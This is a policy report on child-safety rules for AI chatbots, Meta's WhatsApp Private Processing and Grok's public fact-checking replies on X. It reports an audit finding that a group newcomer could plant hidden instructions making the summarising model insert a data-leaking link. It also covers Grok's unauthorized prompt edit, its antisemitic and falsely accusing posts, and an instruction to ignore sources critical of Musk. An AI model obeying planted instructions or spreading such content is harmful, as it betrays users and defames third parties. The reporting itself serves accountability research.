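The law's weak point is that its duties to minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so a company that never checks has fewer duties than one that does. Another California law, AB 1043, should make it harder for companies to avoid knowing from 2027. It requires operating systems and app stores to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age bracket to apps, whose developers then count as knowing it. Meta has lobbied for stricter rules that would make app stores verify ages and obtain a parent's approval. A single check in the app store would spare people from proving their age to every app, but it would also move the work, and some of the blame, from Meta to Apple and Google.

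Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Since no company can rule out these harms with a language model, Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban on minors' use of such tools.

### Australia, Britain and the US government

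Australia has gone further than California. In September 2025, its eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that took effect in March 2026. The codes require AI companion services to keep children from having sexual conversations and from seeing material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A company that breaches them can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social networks, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and X, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The law isn't about AI, but a 14-year-old who loses Snapchat also loses its assistant, My AI. Messaging services are exempt, so the same child can still use Meta AI on WhatsApp, and can also open a standalone chatbot. The ban therefore prevents some accidental encounters with assistants but leaves most of the places where a child would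 look for one.

Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for content that people share with each other. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users, if it searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time could fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government announced plans to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Most bad advice to a teenager is legal, so those duties alone would not cover it.

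US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify every user's age. This would resolve California's problem of companies not knowing which users are minors, but adults would have to prove their age too.

The FTC has so far sought information from companies, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They had to explain how they test chatbots for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, approve characters, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. Because the orders cover both built-in and standalone services, the answers could allow a comparison that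 test accounts can't provide. The agency does not appear to have published any findings. Its earlier study of social media and video services under the same power took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024.

### Parents who don't use the tools

Topic lists and self-harm alerts reach only parents who have set up supervision. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram were supervised at the end of 2022. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, acknowledged at Chatham House later in 2024 that parents don't use the controls the company builds. In April 2026 Meta said the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled since the previous year, but gave no starting figure. If the share was still about 10% in 2025, doubling it would leave about 80% of teenagers unsupervised.

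Families that don't set up supervision probably differ from those that do. Parents who set it up are likely to already ask what their child does online. A teenager whose parents are absent, ill or at work all night has more reason to confide in a chatbot, and it is less likely that anyone will receive the alert. Protections that Meta applies by default, such as the ban on romance and the pause on characters, don't depend on a parent and require only the user's correct age.

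The tools still have value, because even a small share of Meta's teenage users is many people, and one alert could save a life. But Meta shouldn't count an optional control as protection for all its teenage users, and a regulator comparing companies should ask how many teenagers are under supervision before asking what a parent could see.

### Privacy and the loss of useful help

A teenager may have good reasons to keep a conversation from a parent. Some want to ask about contraception or their sexual orientation, and a few are afraid of the parent. The topic list Meta shows parents protects these teenagers fairly well because it reveals little, but for the same reason it gives a worried parent little to act on. Adding more detail would help parents but leave teenagers with less privacy.

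The suicide alerts settle the conflict in favour of the parent, which is surely right for most families. But a teenager whose despair is about what happens at home could be punished because of an alert, and if the evidence was ambiguous, there may have been no suicide risk to report. An expert quoted by the Canadian Press cautioned that the tools aren't infallible (Deschamps, 2026, *Meta to alert parents if their child discusses suicide with AI chatbot*). Human review also means that Meta's reviewers read some of the most private things a teenager has written, but letting software alone decide when to send a family such an alarming message seems worse.

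Age assurance affects everyone's privacy, including that of adults who never use the AI. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, welcomed the extra choices that the August settlement gives families. But in a statement carried by Fortune (2026), she objected that it would "subject all users to invasive age assurance" and limit children's access regardless of their individual needs. Estimating age from existing data is less intrusive than demanding a passport from each user, but it requires Meta to keep analysing people's behaviour to guess an age they may have chosen not to reveal.

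Ruane's second objection applies strongly to chatbots. A 17-year-old with an eating disorder and a 13-year-old doing biology homework get the same teenage assistant. If Meta makes it refuse whole subjects, teenagers who need a plain answer won't get one, and Common Sense Media's testers did find some supportive answers about sexuality and gender among the failures. Restricting kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, would lose less, because the assistant could still explain how contraception works.

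Teenagers who get nothing useful from one chatbot can open another. When Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to match its time limits, it argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". With chatbots, they might move from an assistant that alerts a parent to a standalone companion that doesn't. How often this happens is unknown, but Meta could provide part of the answer by publishing the number of alerts it sends, the number its reviewers reject, the number that parents later call needless, and whether supervised teenagers stop using the assistant after an alert.

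## WhatsApp and the difficulty of monitoring

Meta's topic lists and self-harm alerts work only where Meta can read what a teenager writes to its assistant. On WhatsApp, Meta can read an ordinary chat with the assistant, though not messages between two friends. Since 2025 it has also run AI features whose contents it says it cannot see.

### Three messages about a lump

For end-to-end encryption, each phone creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Two phones use these keys to agree on a code that scrambles their messages, and WhatsApp's servers never hold that code. WhatsApp can see which account wrote to which, and when, but its servers carry only scrambled text.

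If a woman tells her family's WhatsApp group that she has found a lump in her breast, Meta cannot read the message, but any relative can show it to someone else.

If a WhatsApp user asks Meta AI about a lump, Meta receives the message. Encryption still protects it from eavesdroppers in transit, but Meta's servers need the readable text to run the model.

Suppose her brother comes back to eighty unread messages in the group and asks WhatsApp to summarise them. His phone sends the messages, including the one about the lump, to a model on Meta's computers. WhatsApp does this through Private Processing, a system meant to let the model read the messages without Meta being able to read them. Private Processing also runs Writing Help, which suggests wording for messages, and Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to the assistant.

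The brother's request includes messages that other people wrote. Based on how the summary feature worked when reviewers examined it in 2025, his phone would have sent the text of each message and its sender's name, but no photographs. People can use a WhatsApp setting called Advanced Chat Privacy to keep a chat's messages out of AI features. Relatives who don't know about it have in effect let him decide whether to share their messages with the AI.

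### How Private Processing works

Meta introduced the design in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) and describes it in detail in a white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026. A request goes through six steps.

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta. This is a token proving that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
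2. The phone wraps the request in layers of encryption and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, an American internet company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but not the contents. It removes the address and forwards the request to Meta, which therefore doesn't learn whose phone sent it.
3. Meta's system chooses a machine to handle the request. Because it doesn't know who the user is, it cannot steer a particular person to a machine that someone has tampered with.
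4. The machine proves what software it is running. Its AMD processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key unique to the chip. The phone checks the signature and looks for proof that the fingerprint is in a public log signed by Cloudflare, another internet company. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
5. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the chosen machine hold. The model runs in a sealed-off part of the machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that Meta's staff and other software cannot read it.
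6. The machine returns the answer and keeps no copy. In a longer conversation, the phone sends the earlier messages again each time, because the machine has no memory of them.

Some features depart from this design by sending their messages straight to the machine after the anonymous selection in step 3. This direct connection may reveal the phone's IP address to Meta, but not the text of the messages.

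Web searches reveal more because, when a prompt requires current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters, allows at most five per prompt and doesn't attach the user's identity. But a query naming a rare disease and a small town could still identify someone. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

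Outsiders also cannot inspect everything that runs inside the system. Meta promises to give researchers the programs but keeps the models and their standing instructions secret, publishing only their digital fingerprints. A researcher could therefore tell that Meta had changed the assistant's instructions, but not whether the new version handled suicidal users better or worse. The public checks are meant to test whether Meta can read a conversation, and they do little to show whether the assistant's answers are safe.

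### What the security reviews found

Meta hired two security firms to review the system before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that six consultants from Trail of Bits spent a combined twelve working weeks on it in February 2025. The consultants found 28 problems and rated eight as high severity.

One of these would have defeated the software check in step 4. The machine loaded some settings after the processor took its fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used these settings to start a program that copied every message, and the phone would still have accepted the machine as genuine. Another flaw let an attacker who had broken into one machine reuse its proof of identity indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed both, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*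 (2026).

The other firm, NCC Group, reported 21 findings. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta itself was supplying the encryption keys that phones used to hide their requests from Meta. The company could have exploited this to identify users, and it moved the job of supplying keys to an outside company. The report also described how someone who joined a group late might read messages sent before they arrived. The newcomer could post hidden instructions telling the model to put a link in its summary, and a member who clicked the link would send the newcomer the conversation.

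Trail of Bits reported 28 findings. Meta fully resolved 16 before launch, partly resolved four (two of them rated high severity) and chose not to fix eight minor ones. NCC Group reported 21 findings, counted 16 as fixed and rated the other five low risk or below. heise online's *Writing Help* added the two reports together to get 49 vulnerabilities, but that total probably counts some twice, since both firms found that old software never expired.

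The reviewers found serious flaws while Meta could still fix them, which is reassuring. Neither firm found signs that Meta could read or keep messages in the system as designed. But they examined the message summary feature, more than a year before Incognito Chat existed, and Trail of Bits didn't attempt physical attacks on the machines. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the software from public code to confirm that it matched what Meta was running. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that users still had to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in unpublished components and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare.

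### Incognito Chat and its safety checks

Meta announced Incognito Chat on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* contrasted it with other firms' incognito modes, which hide a chat from the user's history but not from the firm. Meta doesn't save the conversation, and the messages disappear by default. Leaving the app or locking the phone ends the session, according to Quartz (2026). TheRouter's *WhatsApp Incognito Chat Launches with Meta AI Private Processing* reported that Meta can tell only that an account used the feature.

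The assistant still has safety rules in this mode. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said that it would steer users who raised harmful topics towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely". Chan (2026) also reported in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* that the mode handled only text at launch, which ruled out sexualised pictures. Users must confirm their age because Meta doesn't admit anyone under 13, but the check as described would let in a 15-year-old.

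Ending the conversation is a sensible response to someone who keeps asking how to make a weapon. If the user is suicidal, it could be the worst moment to stop responding, so what the assistant says before then matters a great deal. Meta has published no figures on how often the assistant ends conversations, and with this design Meta may not know.

Software inside the sealed machine can still check messages. In the summary feature, a second model checks each summary against Meta's standards before the user sees it. But Meta designed Private Processing so that the company cannot learn how such software classifies a message, even by measuring the traffic between components. A classifier could detect that a teenager was suicidal and change the assistant's reply, but it couldn't pass the chat to a human reviewer, and Meta relies on human reviewers to decide whether to alert a parent.

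### Who can see what

The table shows who can see what under normal operation, leaving aside hacked phones and screenshots.

| | Chat between people | Ordinary chat with Meta AI | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Who wrote to whom, but not the text | The text | That the account used the feature |
| Parents using WhatsApp's controls | Groups the teenager joins or leaves | No text | No text |
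| Other members of a group | Everything posted there | Questions and answers posted there | Nothing |
| Regulators | What a participant gives them | Records they can require from Meta | Meta's documents and software, but no text |
| Outside researchers | What participants donate | Their own tests and donated chats | Their own tests |

WhatsApp added parental controls for teenagers in September 2026. Parents can switch Meta AI from its default setting, for ages 13 and over, to a stricter one, and a PIN stops the teenager from changing it back. WhatsApp can also notify parents when the teenager joins or leaves a group, or when a group grows sharply, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp officially launches parental controls for teens* (2026). The tools WABetaInfo describes don't include even the topic lists that parents get on Meta's other apps.

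### Why the public record misleads

A failure becomes public only if someone recognises that the answer was harmful, keeps a copy and gives it to a reporter, a lawyer or an official. Somebody will probably do this in a Facebook group with thousands of members, as with the invented child in the parents' group. It is less likely in a private chat, where the only person who sees the answer may be a 13-year-old who thinks the advice was good.

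The number of reported failures is the number of failures times the share that people report. Suppose an assistant that answers in public fails 1,000 times a month and people report 10% of the failures, while a private assistant fails 10,000 times a month and people report 0.1%. The public record would contain 100 failures for the public assistant and 10 for the private one. Anyone ranking the two by press coverage would wrongly conclude that the public assistant fails more often. Grok's replies on X are easier to study because anyone can count them.

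Personalised answers make reports of harmful answers harder to check. The same question can produce different replies depending on the user's age, the assistant's memory and what came earlier in the conversation. If a mother shows Meta a harmful answer that her son received, staff who type his question into a new account may get a harmless one, which wouldn't disprove her report.

### What test accounts can measure

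Testers can use test accounts to show that a failure is possible, and also to measure the effect of a single change if they hold everything else constant. A researcher could run the same hundred conversations from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 30-year-old, or on WhatsApp and in the standalone app, and repeat each one because a model's replies vary. The published tests of Meta AI and My AI rarely included such comparisons.

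Testers cannot use test accounts to measure how often failures reach real users, because they choose the subjects themselves. If conversations are divided into types, such as recipes, homework and eating disorders, the overall failure rate is the sum of *s* × *f* over all types, where *s* is the share of real conversations that are of a given type and *f* is the share of those that go wrong. Testers can estimate *f*, but they would need to see real conversations to estimate *s*.

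Suppose testers hold 100 conversations about eating disorders and 30 go badly wrong. That puts the failure rate, *f*, at about 30%, with a margin of error from roughly 22% to 40%. If one real conversation in 10,000 is about eating disorders, an assistant that has a billion conversations a month will fail about 30,000 times a month. If it is one in a million, the assistant will fail about 300 times. The same test results are therefore compatible with a hundredfold difference in harm.

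Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If an assistant fails once in every million ordinary conversations, testers sampling at random would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Testers avoid this by going straight to dangerous subjects, which is efficient but leads companies to call their results contrived.

Test accounts are usually new, so they lack the months of personal conversations that may shape an assistant's replies to a real teenager. This matters less in Incognito Chat, where Meta keeps no record of earlier sessions, so a tester's first conversation may be quite similar to a real user's. But nobody, including Meta, can look up what real users ask in that mode, which makes it even harder to estimate from test results how many people are harmed.

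### Donated chat logs

Users can supply the missing information by donating their conversations. The eSafety Commissioner's *What is WhatsApp?* points Australians to a tool for viewing or downloading their Meta AI chat history. A volunteer could download the file, remove names and send it to researchers. Researchers could then estimate how often people raise each subject, use test accounts to measure how often the assistant handles it badly, and multiply the two rates.

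Such a study would still have trouble detecting the most serious harms. If 2,000 volunteers each donated a year of chats at five conversations a month, researchers would have 120,000 conversations. At one severe failure per million conversations, they should expect to find 0.12 failures, so they would most likely find none. They would probably learn much more about how often people ask for medical advice or use the assistant as a friend.

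Volunteers also differ from other users. People in the deepest trouble are unlikely to sign up, and teenagers would normally need a parent's permission, which discourages those who confide in a chatbot because they can't confide in a parent. Volunteers may also delete embarrassing chats before donating the rest. Donated group chats contain messages from members who never agreed to take part, so researchers would do better to collect only one-to-one chats with the assistant.

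An Incognito Chat leaves nothing in the history for a user to donate. WhatsApp users can save reports of what their phone has sent to Private Processing, but these reports are off by default and leave out messages that are no longer available. To preserve a bad answer, a user would probably have to take a screenshot at the time.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European researchers can also request data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but only from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers independent of commercial interests can get data that is already public, such as posts. Researchers at recognised institutions can apply for data that isn't public if they are studying systemic risks, which include risks to children and to mental health.

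The second route opened on 29 October 2025. A national regulator vets each application and decides, normally within 80 working days, whether the company must provide the data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on applications for Meta's data.

It is unclear whether this route applies to chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp. The European Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large platform in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to large audiences. Its *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) explains that the law excludes private messages to "other users" and doesn't mention the assistant. Meta AI isn't another user, so the exclusion doesn't plainly cover chats with it, but these private chats aren't broadcasts on Channels either.

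The Commission has shown that it will treat a built-in assistant as part of a platform's risks. The same day, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of deploying Grok (MLex, *X’s Grok chatbot faces formal EU investigation under Digital Services Act*, 2026). But Grok's output spreads in public posts, so the case is a weaker precedent for a private chat. Researchers would have an easier argument on Facebook and Instagram, where the designation doesn't rest on a single broadcasting feature.

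Some academics want to settle the question in researchers' favour. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue in *Seeing in the dark* for a broad reading of the law's data-access provisions. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* goes further. It calls language models a blind spot in the regulation and recommends that lawmakers extend it to them. An explicit extension would be safer, because Meta could challenge a broad reading in court and researchers would have to wait.

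Even a favourable ruling would have limits. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it has no access to the data, for example because of encryption, and the regulator then has to judge whether that is true. That claim would probably be true for an Incognito Chat. Meta stores ordinary assistant chats on its servers, but they contain medical and sexual details that few users would expect a university to read. Researchers could ask for less, such as monthly counts of self-harm conversations by age group and the share in which the assistant offered a helpline.

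Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to this data. A review that December by Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin-based non-profit, found that significant barriers remained across the platforms it examined.

### Protection from the company and protection by it

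There are strong reasons to keep conversations with AI assistants private. People ask chatbots about abortions, debts and violent partners, and contract workers have read some of what users told Meta AI. A company that cannot read a conversation cannot use it to target advertisements, lose it to hackers or hand it to a court. Some people will ask for help with suicidal thoughts only if they are sure nobody will find out.

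The same protection removes evidence of what the AI said. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks questions to an AI should stay private, but warned of a lack of accountability for its answers. He told the BBC that users have to trust the AI not to mislead them, in a story Adom Online republished as *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot*. Thongbue Wongbandue's family found his messages from Big sis Billie because Messenger had kept them. If the messages had vanished when he closed the app, his family might never have learned that a chatbot had invited him to New York.

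Meta also doesn't consistently protect users' chats from itself. The company removed end-to-end encrypted chats from Instagram on 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta's confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026). Two friends messaging on Instagram now have less protection from Meta than a WhatsApp user talking to its AI.

Meta could recover some of the lost oversight without reading anyone's chats. The sealed machines already export counts that help engineers keep the service running. Meta could add daily totals of how often the assistant detected a suicide risk, offered a helpline or ended a conversation. A total from a machine with only a few users might expose one of them, so Meta would have to combine totals from many machines and add a little random noise. It would also have to relax, at least for totals, its rule against learning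 what the classifiers find.

Totals would show a sudden rise in refusals after an update, but not whether the assistant's words had been kind or dangerous, and they would miss every risk the classifier failed to detect. Someone has to read actual conversations to find these problems. A button could let users choose to save or report an Incognito Chat before it disappeared. This would help users who realised something had gone wrong, but not those who trusted the bad advice.

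## Grok's public replies on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was also X's parent company in 2025. People can talk to it privately or call it into a public thread on X. Its answers in those threads are posts that anyone can read, copy and count, unlike an Incognito Chat on WhatsApp, which disappears when the user closes it.

### How people call Grok into a thread

Since March 2025, anyone who doubts a post on X has been able to reply "@grok is this true?" and get an answer from Grok's account in the same thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 of these exchanges from the feature's first twelve weeks. About 80% of the requests were replies within existing threads, so Grok was usually commenting on something that another person had written. Half of the answers arrived within 2.7 minutes. By early 2026 the median wait was 59 seconds,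 according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*

Grok's input includes earlier posts from the thread as well as the user's question, and it can look up other posts. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that lists tools for analysing X profiles, posts and links. Strangers therefore write much of Grok's input on X, whereas a standalone chatbot's input comes mostly from its user. Some of those strangers would enjoy making Grok post something outrageous.

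Few people see most of Grok's replies. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, and Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found in *Grok in the Wild* that half of the replies they sampled had 20 views or fewer. But a few dozen viewers can be enough to cause harm if they know the person under discussion. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of requests as harassment, such as asking Grok to make someone in a picture bald and obese. The target would probably never find out about such a request in a private chat, but on X the answer can appear under the target's own post.

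### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. It did so in threads about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got an answer that never mentioned baseball.

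The replies went on for a few hours. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said whoever made the change had got around its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

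xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from altering them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Grok's account also began deleting the replies, SpaceDaily reported.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames. Some users deliberately provoked it, but it made some of the Nazi references unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

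Grok's public replies can harm people outside the conversation. In one reply, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the 2025 Texas floods. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appeared to be the video in the screenshot to a TikTok post from 2021. The tagged account seemed unconnected to the woman.

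xAI dated the fault to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought old instructions back into use. To find the harmful lines, staff ran ablations, meaning that they removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are "politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have refused.

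There were other explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts. NPR linked them to a line xAI had added to the public prompt over the preceding weekend, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI removed the line on 8 July. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025).

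These accounts are compatible, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread does most damage when the thread is hateful and the model has learned to write hate fluently. The worst replies followed the 7 July update, which gives some support to xAI's emphasis on the old instructions, but the line added over the weekend was still in the prompt when those replies appeared.

The faulty update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said it had noticed the replies that morning, so Grok kept posting for some hours after the company knew. Grok then posted only images in public for a while. xAI deleted many of the posts, removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

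### One prompt for every thread

Every public reply depends on the same standing instructions, so a change to them takes effect across X at once, and users can't keep the old version. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, put Grok's output at about 450,000 posts over four days in June. At that rate, Grok would have posted some 75,000 replies under the faulty instructions during the 16 hours of the July fault, though most were probably harmless.

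A bad prompt would reach every user of a standalone chatbot just as fast. But on X, people could also see which requests had worked and try them again, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into going further. Grok's earlier posts could also turn up in its own searches. The Grok 4 prompt addressed this by telling the model to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier output it found.

Public replies also let outsiders notice a fault sooner. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. By contrast, Meta's internal standards permitted its chatbots to have romantic chats with children until a reporter obtained the document.

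After May, xAI relied on reviewing and publishing the prompt, a sensible response to an unauthorized edit. But by its own account, the July instructions came back through a code update, so someone reading the latest published prompt might not have seen them. A gradual release would protect against both kinds of failure. If xAI had first tried the July update on 1% of replies, the fault would have affected about 750 replies over the same 16 hours, and staff could have stopped the release the morning they noticed the problem.

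### How often Grok agrees with human fact-checkers

Many people use Grok to check facts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X between February and September 2025, sent to Grok or to the bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. A revised version of the study puts the total at 1,555,275.

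The first version of the study compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with one another 64% of the time. The revision used 188 posts and three professionals. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap had shrunk to 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few posts.

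The 57.9% agreement rate doesn't measure Grok's accuracy, because the professionals often disagreed with each other, and many of the posts must have been hard to classify. Grok agreed with them about as often as they agreed among themselves. That is a respectable result for a bot that answers in minutes, but it doesn't show that Grok's mistakes and the professionals' are equally serious.

In the 100-post sample, versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's developer interface agreed with the professionals more often than the bot on X did. This suggests that something about the deployment on X, such as the bot's instructions or the need for quick, short replies, may have made the answers worse.

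Wack and Warren examined a later period, January and February 2026, after xAI had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. They drew a 10% random sample of requests with wordings such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests. The most common identifiable subjects were war, politics and the economy. Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those true. Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model check a sample of the posts. Excluding claims that the Perplexity model couldn't resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models can share the same errors.

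Their figures also allow a comparison with Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write corrections and X displays those that contributors with differing views rate as helpful. X displayed notes on 1.6% of the posts that Grok had rated true and 7% of those it had rated false, or roughly 160 and 650 posts, so Grok agreed with the displayed note about 80% of the time. Some of the remaining 20% weren't real conflicts, because more than a third of the notes on posts that Grok had rated true added context without disputing the main claim. Grok was rarely copying the notes, because only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one before the first person asked Grok.

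| Grok compared with | When Grok answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers, 188 posts | 2025 (Grok 3) | 57.9% |
| Perplexity's bot on X | 2025 | 52.6% |
| Perplexity's search model, "true" verdicts | Early 2026 | 84.2% |
| Perplexity's search model, "false" verdicts | Early 2026 | 79.8% |
| Displayed Community Notes | Early 2026 | About 80% |

The 2026 figures cover only clear verdicts of true or false, while the 2025 comparisons also allowed answers in between, so the higher figures for 2026 don't prove that Grok improved. In 2025, Grok and Perplexity's bot gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, but they directly contradicted each other in only 13.6% of cases.

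Readers also get little help checking Grok's verdicts. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers. In most of the others, it referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Breaking news

Grok did much worse with a fake video at the start of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, before the release of Grok 4. The AI-generated clip showed a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, and had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers. DFRLab found that the answers sometimes contradicted one another within the same minute. Grok variously placed the airport in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it reported captions that weren't in the video.

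Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Afterwards, Grok cited the note 67 times to say that the video was fake, but it still sometimes called it real. Anyone who wanted to argue that the video was real could therefore take a screenshot of a reply that agreed with them.

Grok handled another wartime rumour better. When a post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, Grok consistently said, in more than 170 replies, that it couldn't verify the claim. A text claim without reliable reporting behind it may be easier to handle than a convincing fake video of a plausible event. In the video cases, accurate news of real strikes sometimes led Grok to treat the fakes as more credible.

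Some newer results for chatbots in general are more encouraging. In an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, though AI summaries in search results did worse (Huo, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). But a study in May found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Both tests used prepared questions, which are easier to control than a live thread where people are arguing.

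### Corrections that people accept

A correction only helps if people believe it. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that the checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen with checks from Perplexity. Grok's replies on X always carry its name, so the partisan split is the more realistic result for that platform.

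Other research suggests that AI corrections can reach people who distrust human ones. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI fact-checks did more than traditional methods to make Republicans less likely to share false posts from their own side. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 that they made by tagging Grok. Within a day, 72% of the corrections people made themselves had drawn a personal attack, compared with none of those made through Grok. People who tag Grok may be less combative to begin with, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using the bot spares them some abuse.

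Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which X's rules don't allow a displayed Community Note to do. When users doubted a post, Grok judged it true about half the time. In Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% of the posts had no note of any kind. When X did display a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

That speed could weaken Community Notes, the slower system. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which estimates that requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. The estimate depends on guessing what would have happened without Grok, and other changes at X may have contributed to the decline. The airport video showed that notes are one of Grok's better sources, so if Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes,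 it is also weakening a source for its own replies.

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, which, unlike Grok's replies, are rated by human contributors before X displays them. In a three-month trial, Li and Bakker (2026) found in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that raters with different political views scored AI-written notes higher than human ones. This is stronger evidence that people across party lines accept AI fact-checks than any about Grok's replies.

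### What outsiders can monitor

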